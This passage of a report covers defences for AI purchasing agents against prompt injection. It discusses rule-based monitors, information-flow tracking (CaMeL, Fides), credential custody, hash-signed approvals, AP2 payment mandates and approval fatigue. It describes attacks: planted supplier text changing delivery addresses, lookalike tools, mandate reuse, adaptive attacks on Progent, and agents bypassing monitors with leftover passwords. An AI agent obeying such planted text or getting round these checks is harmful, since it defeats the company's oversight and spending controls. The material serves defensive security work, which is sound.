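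A second language model would not meet these requirements, because the same text could fool it. At the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, for example, the supervising agent accepted the same forged documents as the agent it supervised. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences that rely on detecting malicious text or training the model to resist it. Attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary code that compares 52 with 40 gives the same answer however persuasive the quote is.

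### The bearings order, step by step

When an agent "places an order", the model only produces a structured request, known as a tool call. Nothing happens until the software around the model carries it out, so the monitor can step in between. For the bearings, the agent might propose this call:

```
create_order(
    supplier   = "S-1047",
    item       = "bearing-6204",
    quantity   = 40,
    unit_price = 95.00 EUR,
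    deliver_to = "Plant 2"
)
```

The monitor first resolves the names. It looks up S-1047 in the list of approved suppliers and Plant 2 in the company's own address list. It also works out the total itself, including any delivery charge, and does not rely on a figure from the agent. Then it applies the policy for this task:

```
when the agent calls create_order:
    refuse if the supplier is not S-1047
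    refuse if the quantity is not 40
    refuse if the address is not Plant 2's on the company list
    refuse if the total exceeds 4000 EUR
    ask the planner if the item is not bearing-6204
    otherwise allow

when the agent calls read_catalogue, read_quote or read_stock:
    allow

when the agent calls anything else:
    refuse
```

The monitor forwards the order for 40 bearings because it passes every test. Orders for 42, 52 or 80 bearings fail the quantity test, and an order with the false address from the supplier's quote fails the address test. If the supplier has discontinued the bearing and the agent proposes 40 replacements at €98 each, the monitor holds the order for the planner to decide. The final rule stops the agent from approving its own request or emailing the supplier, because the policy allows neither action.

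To stop the agent from placing the correct order twice, the monitor also has to reserve the money and check the request number before it allows the call.

The monitor should forward the address it looked up, not the words "Plant 2". Otherwise, someone could change the address record between the check and the order going out. ZTAC, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, guards against this kind of change by identifying the exact object of an action before deciding whether to allow it, then checking that the action reaches that same object.

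### Rules on calls and their arguments

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that check an agent's actions against rules from systems that track how information moves through the agent. The policy above consists of rules. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a general system for writing and enforcing them.

A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. When the agent makes a call, Progent tests the "forbid" rules for that tool before the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error so the agent can try something else. A company can also add permanent rules, such as a ban on unapproved suppliers, that take priority over the rules for a single task.

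A language model drafts the rules from the planner's request before the agent has read any outside material, so she doesn't have to write them herself. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more, and by then a supplier's text could influence it. Progent therefore checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If no such call exists, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

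Suppose the planner had asked for up to 40 bearings and the stock records showed that Plant 2 needed 35. Lowering the limit to 35 would take effect at once, but adding a second delivery address would require approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of changes widened the permissions.

The solver compares the new rules with the old ones, not with the planner's request, so it would not detect that the first draft left out the quantity. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can give an agent more access than it needs. In one of their test sets, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Manually written rules stopped all of these attacks. For routine reordering, a company could have a person write one template and let ordinary software fill in the supplier,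 item, quantity and address from the requisition.

According to Zhou and Zhang, AgentSpec applies its rules when particular events occur, such as an attempt to create an order. These rules can test only what the software can observe, so a rule for urgent orders needs a reliable field that marks an order as urgent. Another system in the survey, VIGIL, checks the sequence of events, so a company could use it to require a stock check before every order.

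### Tracking where each value came from

A rule can catch the false address because the planner named Plant 2. Suppose instead she had asked for delivery to whichever plant was short of bearings, and the supplier's quote included an instruction for automated purchasing systems to choose Plant 5. Plant 5 is on the company's address list, so the order would pass a rule that accepted any company address. Nothing in the order would show that the supplier had chosen the destination.

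Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to each piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which data is either trusted or untrusted and software labels anything it computes from untrusted data as untrusted. The company can mark its stock records as trusted and suppliers' quotes as untrusted, then require a trusted label on every delivery address. "Plant 5" then passes if it came from the stock records and fails if it came from the quote.

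The company can't require trusted data everywhere. If the price of €95 came from the quote, the total of €3,800 is untrusted as well, and a ban on untrusted values would block the legitimate order. As *APEX* (2026) points out, agents often need outside information to do their work, so a check cannot reject information just because it is untrusted. The policy needs a separate rule for each argument. It might accept a price from the quote if the total is within the ceiling, but never an address. ToolFence, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, checks both where sensitive values came from and whether calls stay within a budget.

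Data is difficult to track through a language model because anything the model writes after reading the quote might reflect the supplier's text. The software therefore has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that can keep the quote away from the main model. Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. When the agent needs the price, a second model with no access to tools reads the quote, and the software can restrict its answer to a number. The number may be wrong, but it cannot carry an instruction to change the address. Before any important action, Fides checks the labels against the policy.

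CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. A model that has seen only the user's request writes the whole plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is software that runs the program line by line, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy at every tool call. A plan for the bearings might look like this:

```
quote   = read_quote("S-1047")
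price   = extract_number(quote, "unit price")
address = company_address("Plant 2")
create_order("S-1047", "bearing-6204", 40, price, address)
```

The agent reads the quote only after the program is written, so text planted in the quote can't add a step. It could still change the price, so the policy must check the total at the program's last line. If the model had written a program that took the address from the quote, the interpreter would have a record of where the address came from and could refuse the order.

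These labels help only if they are assigned correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that such systems generally trust whatever the user types. If the planner pasted the supplier's false address into her request, the system would treat the address as trusted. The same researchers report that the deployed form of Fides treats unlabeled data as trusted. For suppliers' documents, it would be safer to treat unlabeled data as untrusted.

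Tracking where values come from also does little to catch the model's own mistakes. If CaMeL's planning model wrote 52 when the planner had asked for 40, the number would come from the trusted part of the system, so catching it would require a separate rule. A purchasing monitor therefore needs rules on the values themselves as well as checks on their origins.

CaMeL's interpreter is fairly complicated. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's features make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information goes. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security, which would come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor.

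### Keeping the purchasing credential away from the agent

A monitor can block only the orders that pass through it. *APEX* covers only actions that go through interfaces someone has registered with it. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that relays calls between the agent and its tools, but the proxy does not intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Progent's rules also don't cover clicks on a screen, which an agent in a browser might use to place an order.

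An agent could also bypass the monitor by signing in to the purchasing system with a manager's leftover password. One remedy is to give the purchasing credential to an intermediary and let the agent only propose orders. The intermediary checks each proposal, then signs in and places the order itself. An agent that bypassed the intermediary would have no credential to sign in with.

Zhou and Zhang describe two designs of this kind. MiniScope relays the agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a credential it could reuse elsewhere. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation. A custodian, the program that holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. If the planner approved 40 bearings and the agent submitted an order for 52, the custodian would refuse the order because it didn't match the approval.

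The intermediary that holds the credential must also check each request against a policy, because if it carried out every correctly formatted request, it would be another confused deputy. The company also has to remove any other credentials the agent can reach, including the planner's open browser session, old passwords and access to email.

Other systems put the check at a lower level. ceLLMate intercepts the web requests that a browser sends, and AgentBound confines the programs that connect an agent to its tools. These systems can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss, but someone has to work out what each request does. A browser may send dozens of requests while the agent visits a supplier's website, and the monitor must identify the one that places the order.

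### When the checks enforce the wrong limits

A system can lose the approved limits when it issues a credential, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the emailed summary. They express the condition that such a system breaks as a formula:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

Here, `P` is the approved policy, and `M(P)` is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice. `E(M(P))` is the set of effects those controls would allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. The function `α` translates those effects into the policy's terms, and `⟦P⟧` is the set of effects the policy permits. The formula means that the controls must allow only effects that the policy permits.

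In the mail example, the user has approved only sending summary S to Alice:

| Part of the formula | In the mail example |
|---|---|
| `P` | Send summary S to Alice |
| `M(P)` | A credential with general permission to send mail |
| `E(M(P))` | Any message to any recipient |
| One effect, after `α` | Send S to Bob |
| `⟦P⟧` | Send S to Alice, and nothing else |

The credential lets the agent send S to Bob, which is not in the permitted set, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob and the mail service checks the credential perfectly. Watching an agent behave well therefore cannot show that the condition holds. To fix this, the company must either have the mail service check the recipient and content or put a monitor in front of it that does.

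Translating the bearings order into the policy's terms could also go wrong. The policy names Plant 2, while the order contains a street address. If the company's list still had Plant 2's old address, the monitor would treat a delivery there as a delivery to Plant 2 and allow it. A tool can also do more than its name suggests. If a new version of `create_order` also signed the company up for monthly deliveries, a policy that was adequate for the old version would not account for them.

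Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, descriptions of everything a tool may access, send or change. Someone would have to update them whenever the tool changed. Software could then check each action against the policy automatically, provided that the policy and the effects are in a suitably simple logical form, the translation misses no possible effect, and no route bypasses the controls. To enforce a limit on total spending, the check has to consider whole sequences of orders.

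The condition covers only what the controls must prevent. A monitor that refused every order would satisfy it. So would one that enforced a policy with the wrong quantity, because the formula takes the approved policy as given.

### How well these defences work

Researchers usually test these systems by giving an agent ordinary tasks and planting malicious instructions in the material it reads. They count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a 2024 set of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, or ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers ten kinds of agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 task-attack pairs.

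The table gives results without each defence, then with it. The 2026 results come from researchers who did not develop the defence they tested. The 2025 results come from the developers' own papers and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Defence | Tested by | Test set | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Li and colleagues, 2026 | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 55.5% → 5.8% | 37.8% → 1.7% |
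| Progent | Li and colleagues, 2026 | AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.0% → 16.1% | 20.6% → 1.6% |
| Progent | Li and colleagues, 2026 | AgentDyn | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.4% → 10.6% | 11.9% → 0% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, 2026 | AgentDyn | The same three | 55.4–57.0% → 0% | 11.9–37.8% → 0% |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, 2026 | Part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% → 27.1% | 25.8% → 4.2% |
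| Progent | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | About the same | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | ASB | GPT-4o | About the same | 70.3% → 3.9% |
| CaMeL | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025 | AgentDojo | o3 | 84% → 77% | 0% with CaMeL |
| Fides | Costa and colleagues, 2025 | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 8% more than a basic agent | 0% with Fides |
| Fides | Costa and colleagues, 2025 | AgentDojo | o1 | 16% more than a basic agent | 0% with Fides |

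The CaMeL figures for AgentDojo come from Narisetty and colleagues. Fides stopped every attack only when it had suitable policies, and its task figures come from runs that enforced those policies. With the policy checks off, Fides completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic agent because of its extra machinery. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentSpec, MiniScope and SUDP but give no test results.

Successful attacks fell sharply in every comparison, but in the 2026 tests the agents also completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to its fixed plan. Their tasks require steps that the agent discovers only along the way, such as logging in at a checkout or fetching a code from an email, and CaMeL's program can't accommodate them.

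This weakness barely shows up on the older benchmark, AgentDojo, because only six of its 97 tasks need such replanning. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of those six. CaMeL also needs extensive policies prepared for each group of tasks, so *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left it out of its AgentDyn tests.

Progent can change its rules during a task, but it also did poorly on AgentDyn. The average AgentDyn task takes about seven steps with 33 tools available, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that the model writing the rules often gave the wrong permissions when there were many tools. These errors built up over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful action.

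Li is also the lead author of *DRIFT*, whose defence completed more AgentDyn tasks than Progent did, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so it provides little evidence about a monitor that would stop and ask the planner about a replacement bearing. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues deliberately chose some older ones because developers have probably trained newer models to resist the standard attacks.

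Strict rules should hinder the bearings order less than most of these tasks, because the planner has already specified the supplier, quantity, ceiling and plant, and the agent needs only a few tools. Many purchases are less definite. *AutoDojo* classes only 8 of AgentDyn's 20 shopping tasks as fully specified. If the planner asked for "something to replace the worn bearing", rules written in advance would either block many suitable parts or allow some unsuitable ones.

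Most of these results also come from attacks that existed before the defence did, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first. Narisetty and colleagues tried this against Progent by disguising the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already approved, hoping that the model writing the rules would permit it. The attack succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attack. They suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The result is encouraging but preliminary. It comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is also building security tools on the same approach. Shi and colleagues found that three attacks designed with Progent in mind raised the success rate only slightly, even though their test automatically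 approved every change that loosened the rules.

An attacker may not need to break the rules. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to prevent them. Similarly, if the planner had allowed either of two approved bearings, a supplier could persuade the agent to buy the more expensive one, and the order would pass every check.

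The protection also adds running costs. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, and they report that CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The expense may be small for a €3,800 order, but the delay could matter when a machine has stopped.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the hardest problem is tasks in which outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does. For example, the planner might ask the agent to read the supplier's reply and accept any reasonable substitute it offers. A strict monitor would block the order because the supplier chose the part, while a looser one would let the supplier sell her almost anything. CaMeL asks the user to confirm the action, which leaves the planner to decide whether the substitute is acceptable.

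## Tying a human approval to one exact order

When a monitor stops an order and asks the planner to confirm it, her answer helps only if the supplier receives the order she saw. An ordinary approval button doesn't guarantee that. Suppose she sees 40 bearings for €3,800, addressed to Plant 2, and clicks "Approve". The system stores "request 318: approved" and later builds the order from whatever the draft then contains. If the agent changes the delivery address in between, the order goes out with the new address and her approval. Dynamics 365 blocks such edits if the company has turned on change management, but an order may pass through other programs on its way to the supplier.

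The screen can also be wrong from the start. Blackburn and colleagues describe a case in which two people approve a payment on a screen, but the file the company then sends to its bank doesn't match what the screen showed. The company's records show both approvals, and the bank can't tell that the two people approved something different.

### Signing the order itself

The remedy is for the planner to sign the contents of the order. This relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing one character of the text changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. Approval then works like this:

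1. The purchasing system writes out the order in a fixed form, with the same fields, sequence and units every time.
2. An approval app on the planner's phone displays that text and computes its hash.
3. The planner agrees by giving her fingerprint, and the phone signs the hash with a private key that stays in its secure chip.
4. The executor, the program that sends orders to suppliers, recomputes the hash from the order it is about to send. It compares the result with the hash the planner signed and checks her signature.
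5. If both checks pass, the executor marks the approval as used and sends the order.

The fixed form of the bearings order might be:

```
request     = 318
supplier    = S-1047
item        = bearing-6204
quantity    = 40
total       = 3800.00 EUR
deliver_to  = Plant 2, 14 Dock Road
valid_until = 2026-10-07T17:00:00Z
```

Suppose the agent replaces the address after the planner has signed. The hashes below are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes with 64 characters.

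| | Delivery address | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Order the planner signed | Plant 2, 14 Dock Road | `5e0c…91b7` |
| Order the executor is about to send | Unit 6, 80 Mill Lane | `c83f…2d04` |

The hashes differ, so the executor blocks the order. It would also block the order if the agent had changed the quantity to 42.

The text's format has to be fixed because "3800" and "3800.00" produce different hashes, and the executor would reject a valid order over that difference. Leaving out a field is more dangerous because the signature protects only what is in the text. Blackburn and colleagues would include the payer, payee, destination, amount, currency and fees, among other things. That list suits a payment, but a purchase order also needs the item, quantity and delivery address.

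The hash alone does not stop the agent from sending the same order twice, because identical orders have identical hashes. To prevent this, the executor has to record that request 318 is complete and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

Signing also limits what an agent can do with the manager's leftover password. If approving an order for 80 bearings requires his fingerprint and a key stored in his phone, the agent can log in as him but cannot approve the order. The company must also disable every other way to approve orders, including the old approval button.

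### A display the agent cannot control

The planner's phone is a better place for the approval than her browser, because an agent that works in her browser could change the text on the page or click the approval button itself.

A separate app can still fail if it shows one thing and signs another. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, lists two ways this can happen. The readable summary may differ from the underlying fields, or an attacker may put a decoy on the screen while the app signs the real transaction. The app should therefore produce its display from the same text it hashes, and never show a summary that the agent wrote.

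None of this helps if the false address was already in the draft when the planner signed it. The hashes would match, because the executor would be sending exactly what she approved. The app can check the address against the company's own list and mark it as unknown if it isn't there, but she still has to read the warning.

### The precedent in EU payment rules

Banks in the European Union have had to tie approvals to payment details since September 2019, a requirement known as dynamic linking. When a remote payment needs strong authentication, article 5 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee. The bank must then generate an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.

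The rule does not cover the goods or the delivery address. If the planner's agent paid the right supplier €3,800 for bearings addressed to a stranger, the code would still be valid. The rule also applies at the time of payment, which may be weeks after the supplier has shipped. Article 17 lets banks skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national authority accepts that they are at least as secure.

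### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties the human approval to the purchase as well as the payment. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and so treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

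| Role | In the bearings purchase | May a language model handle its communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The planner's agent, which finds the bearings and assembles the order | Yes, normally |
| Merchant | The supplier, which sets the price and completes the sale | Yes |
| Credential provider | The source of the payment credential, such as a digital wallet | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that takes payments for the supplier | Yes |
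| Trusted surface | The screen on which the planner approves | No |

Ordinary deterministic code must do the checking in every role. One company can play several roles. For example, the documentation describes a shopping agent's provider that also supplies the trusted surface inside its app. The planner would then depend on that provider to keep its language model away from the approval screen.

A mandate is a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy or pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be closed, authorising one finished purchase, or open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

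With the planner present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket with 40 bearings on the supplier's system.
2. The supplier writes a checkout document with the goods and prices, and signs it.
3. The agent chooses a means of payment and drafts closed checkout and payment mandates. Each contains the hash of the supplier's signed document.
4. The trusted surface shows the planner the contents. She confirms with a fingerprint or similar, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
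5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the hash with that of its latest checkout document, and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The supplier and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash, so a thief who stole the payment mandate could not use it to pay for a different basket. The hash protects the delivery address only if the supplier includes the address in the checkout document, because AP2 leaves that document's contents to the shopping protocol the parties use. The sample in AP2's documentation lists the merchant, the product, the price and a shipping policy, but no address.

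A hash can also reveal an order, because someone who saw the hash of a short, predictable document could try likely orders until one matched. The specification prevents this by requiring a type of signature that includes randomness, but AP2's security guidance allows other types if the document itself contains enough randomness. *AP2 Mandates*, from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard designed to work with AP2, points out this inconsistency. It says UCP checkouts contain enough randomness because each session has a unique identifier.

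### Buying while the planner is away

Version 0.2 added purchases in which the person is absent. The planner approves conditions on the trusted surface and leaves, and the agent completes the purchase later. Her open mandates for the bearings might contain:

```
open checkout mandate
    allowed merchant = the approved supplier
    line item        = bearing-6204, quantity 40

open payment mandate
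    amount           = at most 4000.00 EUR
    allowed payee    = the approved supplier
    reference        = hash of the open checkout mandate

both
    agent's public key, expiry time
```

Once the supplier has signed a checkout, the agent writes the closed mandates, signs them with its private key, and sends them with the open mandates. The public key in the open mandates prevents anyone else from using them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

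| Who verifies | Planner present | Planner absent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The signature from the trusted surface, and that the hash matches its own checkout | The signature on the open mandate, the agent's signature, the hash, and the conditions on merchant and goods |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The signature on the closed payment mandate | Both signatures, and the conditions on amount, payee and means of payment |
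| Payment processor | That the payment credential is for this checkout | The same, and that the checkout belongs to the open checkout mandate |

These checks would stop several of the unapproved orders. The quantity has to match exactly, so the supplier should refuse an order for 42 or 52 bearings. It should also refuse two orders for 20 each, because the rule doesn't allow an agent to split one open mandate across several checkouts.

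Verifiers accept a poor order if it meets the conditions. If the supplier raises its price from €95 to €100 per bearing, 40 bearings cost exactly €4,000, and every verifier still accepts the order. AP2 acknowledges that planted text may lead an agent to choose badly, but says that checking the conditions keeps the worst-case effects "strictly bounded". However, the checks limit only the effects that the conditions cover. AP2 defines no condition on the delivery address, so an order with the false address from the supplier's quote could also pass.

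A company could define an extra condition for the address, but it would need to specify the condition's name, data format and method of checking, and the supplier would need software that applied it. Without such a condition, a supplier that is unsure whether an order meets the buyer's wishes can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, which brings the planner back to approve the finished order. The error offers little protection if the supplier itself planted the address.

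Software can write or read even a simple condition incorrectly. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so a €4,000 ceiling is written as 400000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the agent's software wrote 4000, the ceiling would be €40 and the order would fail. If a verifier read 400000 as euros, the ceiling would allow orders of up to €400,000.

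### Using one open mandate twice

Suppose the agent submits the bearings order and the connection drops. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule is sensible because the unanswered order may have gone through, but it relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. The documentation assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning its language model.

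A company can enforce the rule better by keeping the agent's signing key in ordinary code outside the model. That code would sign one closed mandate and not sign another until it had verified a signed rejection. AP2 requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts.

AP2 also allows, but does not require, credential providers, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens they have already issued. The credential provider is probably best placed to do this, because it sees every payment mandate for the planner's card and receives a receipt for each payment. It could store each open mandate it has accepted and refuse a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first had failed.

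If the planner had allowed any of three suppliers, the agent could order 40 bearings from each, and each supplier would see only one valid order. The credential provider would see all three orders if the agent used the same provider every time. But if the agent could pay with cards from two providers, each provider might accept one order. The planner can prevent this by naming a single card in the open payment mandate.

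Repeated purchases have stricter rules. The planner could allow 12 monthly orders with a total budget of €45,600. A verifier must then count earlier purchases and track what the agent has spent, and AP2 requires it to add each approved amount to the total. It would make sense to require the same record-keeping for a mandate that allows one purchase. Aviv and colleagues do so in their list of security requirements, which lets an open mandate cover several purchases only if its recurrence and budget conditions permit them.

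### Published attacks and repairs

Researchers attacked version 0.1 of AP2 soon after its first release, in two studies summarised by Aviv and colleagues. Debi and colleagues showed a shopping agent malicious content that made it change its product rankings and leak the user's data, even though the mandates were properly signed. Lan and colleagues found that an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

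Aviv and colleagues then examined version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk. They demonstrated five attacks that together cover those eight.

| Weakness | What the attacker does | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| A language model decides whether to warn the user that a mandate is too broad | A merchant says that a $50 camera may need an $80 ceiling, and its quote leaves out the payee | Ordinary code enforces the user's limit, and the trusted surface shows the exact maximum and any missing restriction |
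| The agent finds tools by name, and the credential provider trusts any caller on a familiar connection | A competitor offers a tool with a similar name, collects transaction numbers and uses them to call the credential provider's tools | Tie each tool to one server, and make callers sign requests with their identity and role |
| A credential provider stores several merchants' tokens together | A merchant submits a rival's transaction number and receives the token of the rival's customer | Record which merchant each token belongs to, and check who is asking |
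| The agent accepts an almost correct web address for the protocol | An attacker substitutes a lookalike address that offers only version 0.1 | Require an exact match, and otherwise abandon the purchase |
| Verifiers accept risk information that the agent wrote | A thief with a stolen card number claims to have passed an extra identity check | Accept risk information only from a signed, authorised source |

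In the camera attack, a careless software update has already weakened the rule for when the agent should warn the user. The trusted surface correctly shows the $80 ceiling, but the user signs because the merchant has described the ceiling as headroom for extra costs and the agent has not objected. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. A bearings supplier could similarly claim that delivery costs might raise a €3,800 order to €4,900. If the approval app stored the planner's original €4,000 ceiling, it could refuse to sign a higher one without first asking her to change the stored limit.

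Whether the attack on risk information works depends on how the system was built. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects this information when it creates the mandate. Aviv and colleagues report that AP2's sample software instead lets the shopping agent fill it in, and that no verifier checks where it came from. A company that reused the sample code would therefore be vulnerable to the attack.

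The five attacks change what the agent, the user or a verifier relies on before or around the signing, without forging a signature. A company therefore can't assume that valid mandates mean a sound purchase. The researchers had no complete public deployment to test, so they built one. Each attack works only if the system has the weakness listed for it in the table, and the results don't show how common these weaknesses will be in real products.

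The researchers also built a scanner that checks a company's software for the weaknesses. It found 14 of the 18 they had planted in their own test systems. One of the four it missed was poisoned context influencing a mandate in a system with several cooperating agents, which is similar to what the false line in the supplier's quote does.

### Mandates as evidence

If the planner says she never approved a delivery, AP2 lets the parties gather the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and the two receipts. An investigator verifies the signatures, recomputes the hash of the supplier's checkout, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

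For the duplicated order, the evidence might be one open mandate from the planner and two closed mandates signed by the agent, which would show that the agent had signed twice under one approval. If the supplier had accepted a closed mandate for 52 bearings under an open mandate for 40, the evidence would show that the supplier had failed to check the quantity. AP2 leaves payment networks to decide who bears the loss, and aims to give them evidence on which to base their rules.

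A signature proves only that someone used a particular key on particular data, so AP2's specification goes too far in saying that this evidence can establish what the user saw. If the trusted surface displayed €3,800 but signed €4,900, the mandate would still verify. The key may not be the planner's, because AP2 allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key once the user has agreed on the provider's screen. In that case, the evidence amounts to the provider's word that she agreed.

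The evidence also has to last, but AP2 leaves its storage and retrieval to others. Aviv and colleagues warn that routine key changes can make old mandates impossible to verify, and that rules on deleting personal data can require the deletion of records needed in a dispute. A company should therefore keep each mandate and the public keys that were valid when it was signed.

Mastercard and Google introduced a related standard, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It links a user to a cryptographic key, often through her device, and records her conditions in a credential that merchants, card networks and banks can verify independently. Each sees only the parts it needs. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 defines how people create and share their consent, while Verifiable Intent provides the means of proving it. A bank could use the credential to check what the planner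 allowed without relying on the supplier's logs.

Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls Verifiable Intent a "tamper-proof log" of actions users have authorised. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since a signature reveals changes but doesn't prevent someone from deleting the record. A log also can't correct a misleading approval screen.

Both standards now belong to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which let people sign in without passwords. On 28 April 2026 it announced two working groups. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on how agents prove they act for a user, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. The alliance announced no timetable for draft specifications.

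### From shoppers to purchasing departments

Although Kaushik lists enterprise use among the alliance's aims, AP2 is designed around a shopper at a checkout. It would suit a planner who buys bearings on a supplier's website with a company card, but it fits less well when the supplier delivers first and the company pays the invoice after a three-way match. AP2 can record a later payment date, and parties can add new payment methods. However, if the supplier delivers only 38 of the 40 bearings, the company should pay €3,610, but the closed payment mandate is for €3,800, so someone would have to approve a new mandate.

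More seriously, AP2's mandates have no field for the signer's position, her approval limit or a second approver. The supplier can verify that the planner signed an order for 80 bearings, but not that her employer lets her spend €7,600. Such an order could pass all of AP2's checks without the manager's approval it needed.

In the protocol that Blackburn and colleagues propose for ChainIT, a company keeps a versioned record of who may act, in what role, up to what limit, and with whose approval. Once a payment has any approvals it needs and the money is reserved, the system issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. Software then checks ten conditions, including that the person still has authority, that the hash still matches, and that the credential is valid and unused. The payment goes ahead only if all ten hold. An agent can make routine payments alone, but a new payee, a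 changed destination or a higher amount requires a person with the necessary authority to approve the exact hash, using a biometric check. That approval doesn't widen the agent's standing permission.

In this paper, a company describes its own architecture. The paper works through an example but reports no measurements of how often the system would block legitimate payments, how much delay it would add or how well it would withstand an attack.

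A company can tie approvals to exact orders without ChainIT, AP2 or any change by its suppliers. It can set up its own executor to send a purchase order only if the required approvers have signed its hash. For the order of 80 bearings, the planner and the manager would both have to sign the same text, including the delivery address. The supplier would receive an ordinary purchase order. As with a monitor, this works only if the agent has no other way to order from the supplier.

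## Whether the person who approves has checked

A manager can approve the order for 80 bearings with his fingerprint without reading it. His signature identifies the order he approved, and the company can hold him to it, but it doesn't show that he compared the quantity with the stock at Plant 2. A company that relies on his approval needs to know how often he would refuse a bad order. The published measurements suggest that people approve many bad orders.

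### Too many requests and too little information

Suppose agents across the company send one manager 500 requests a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take him 4 hours 10 minutes. If he has only an hour for approvals, he can spend about seven seconds on each request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that as agents spread, users will face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex.

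Some people stop checking what they approve. *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 paper on agent permissions, reports that 13 of 16 users surveyed chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

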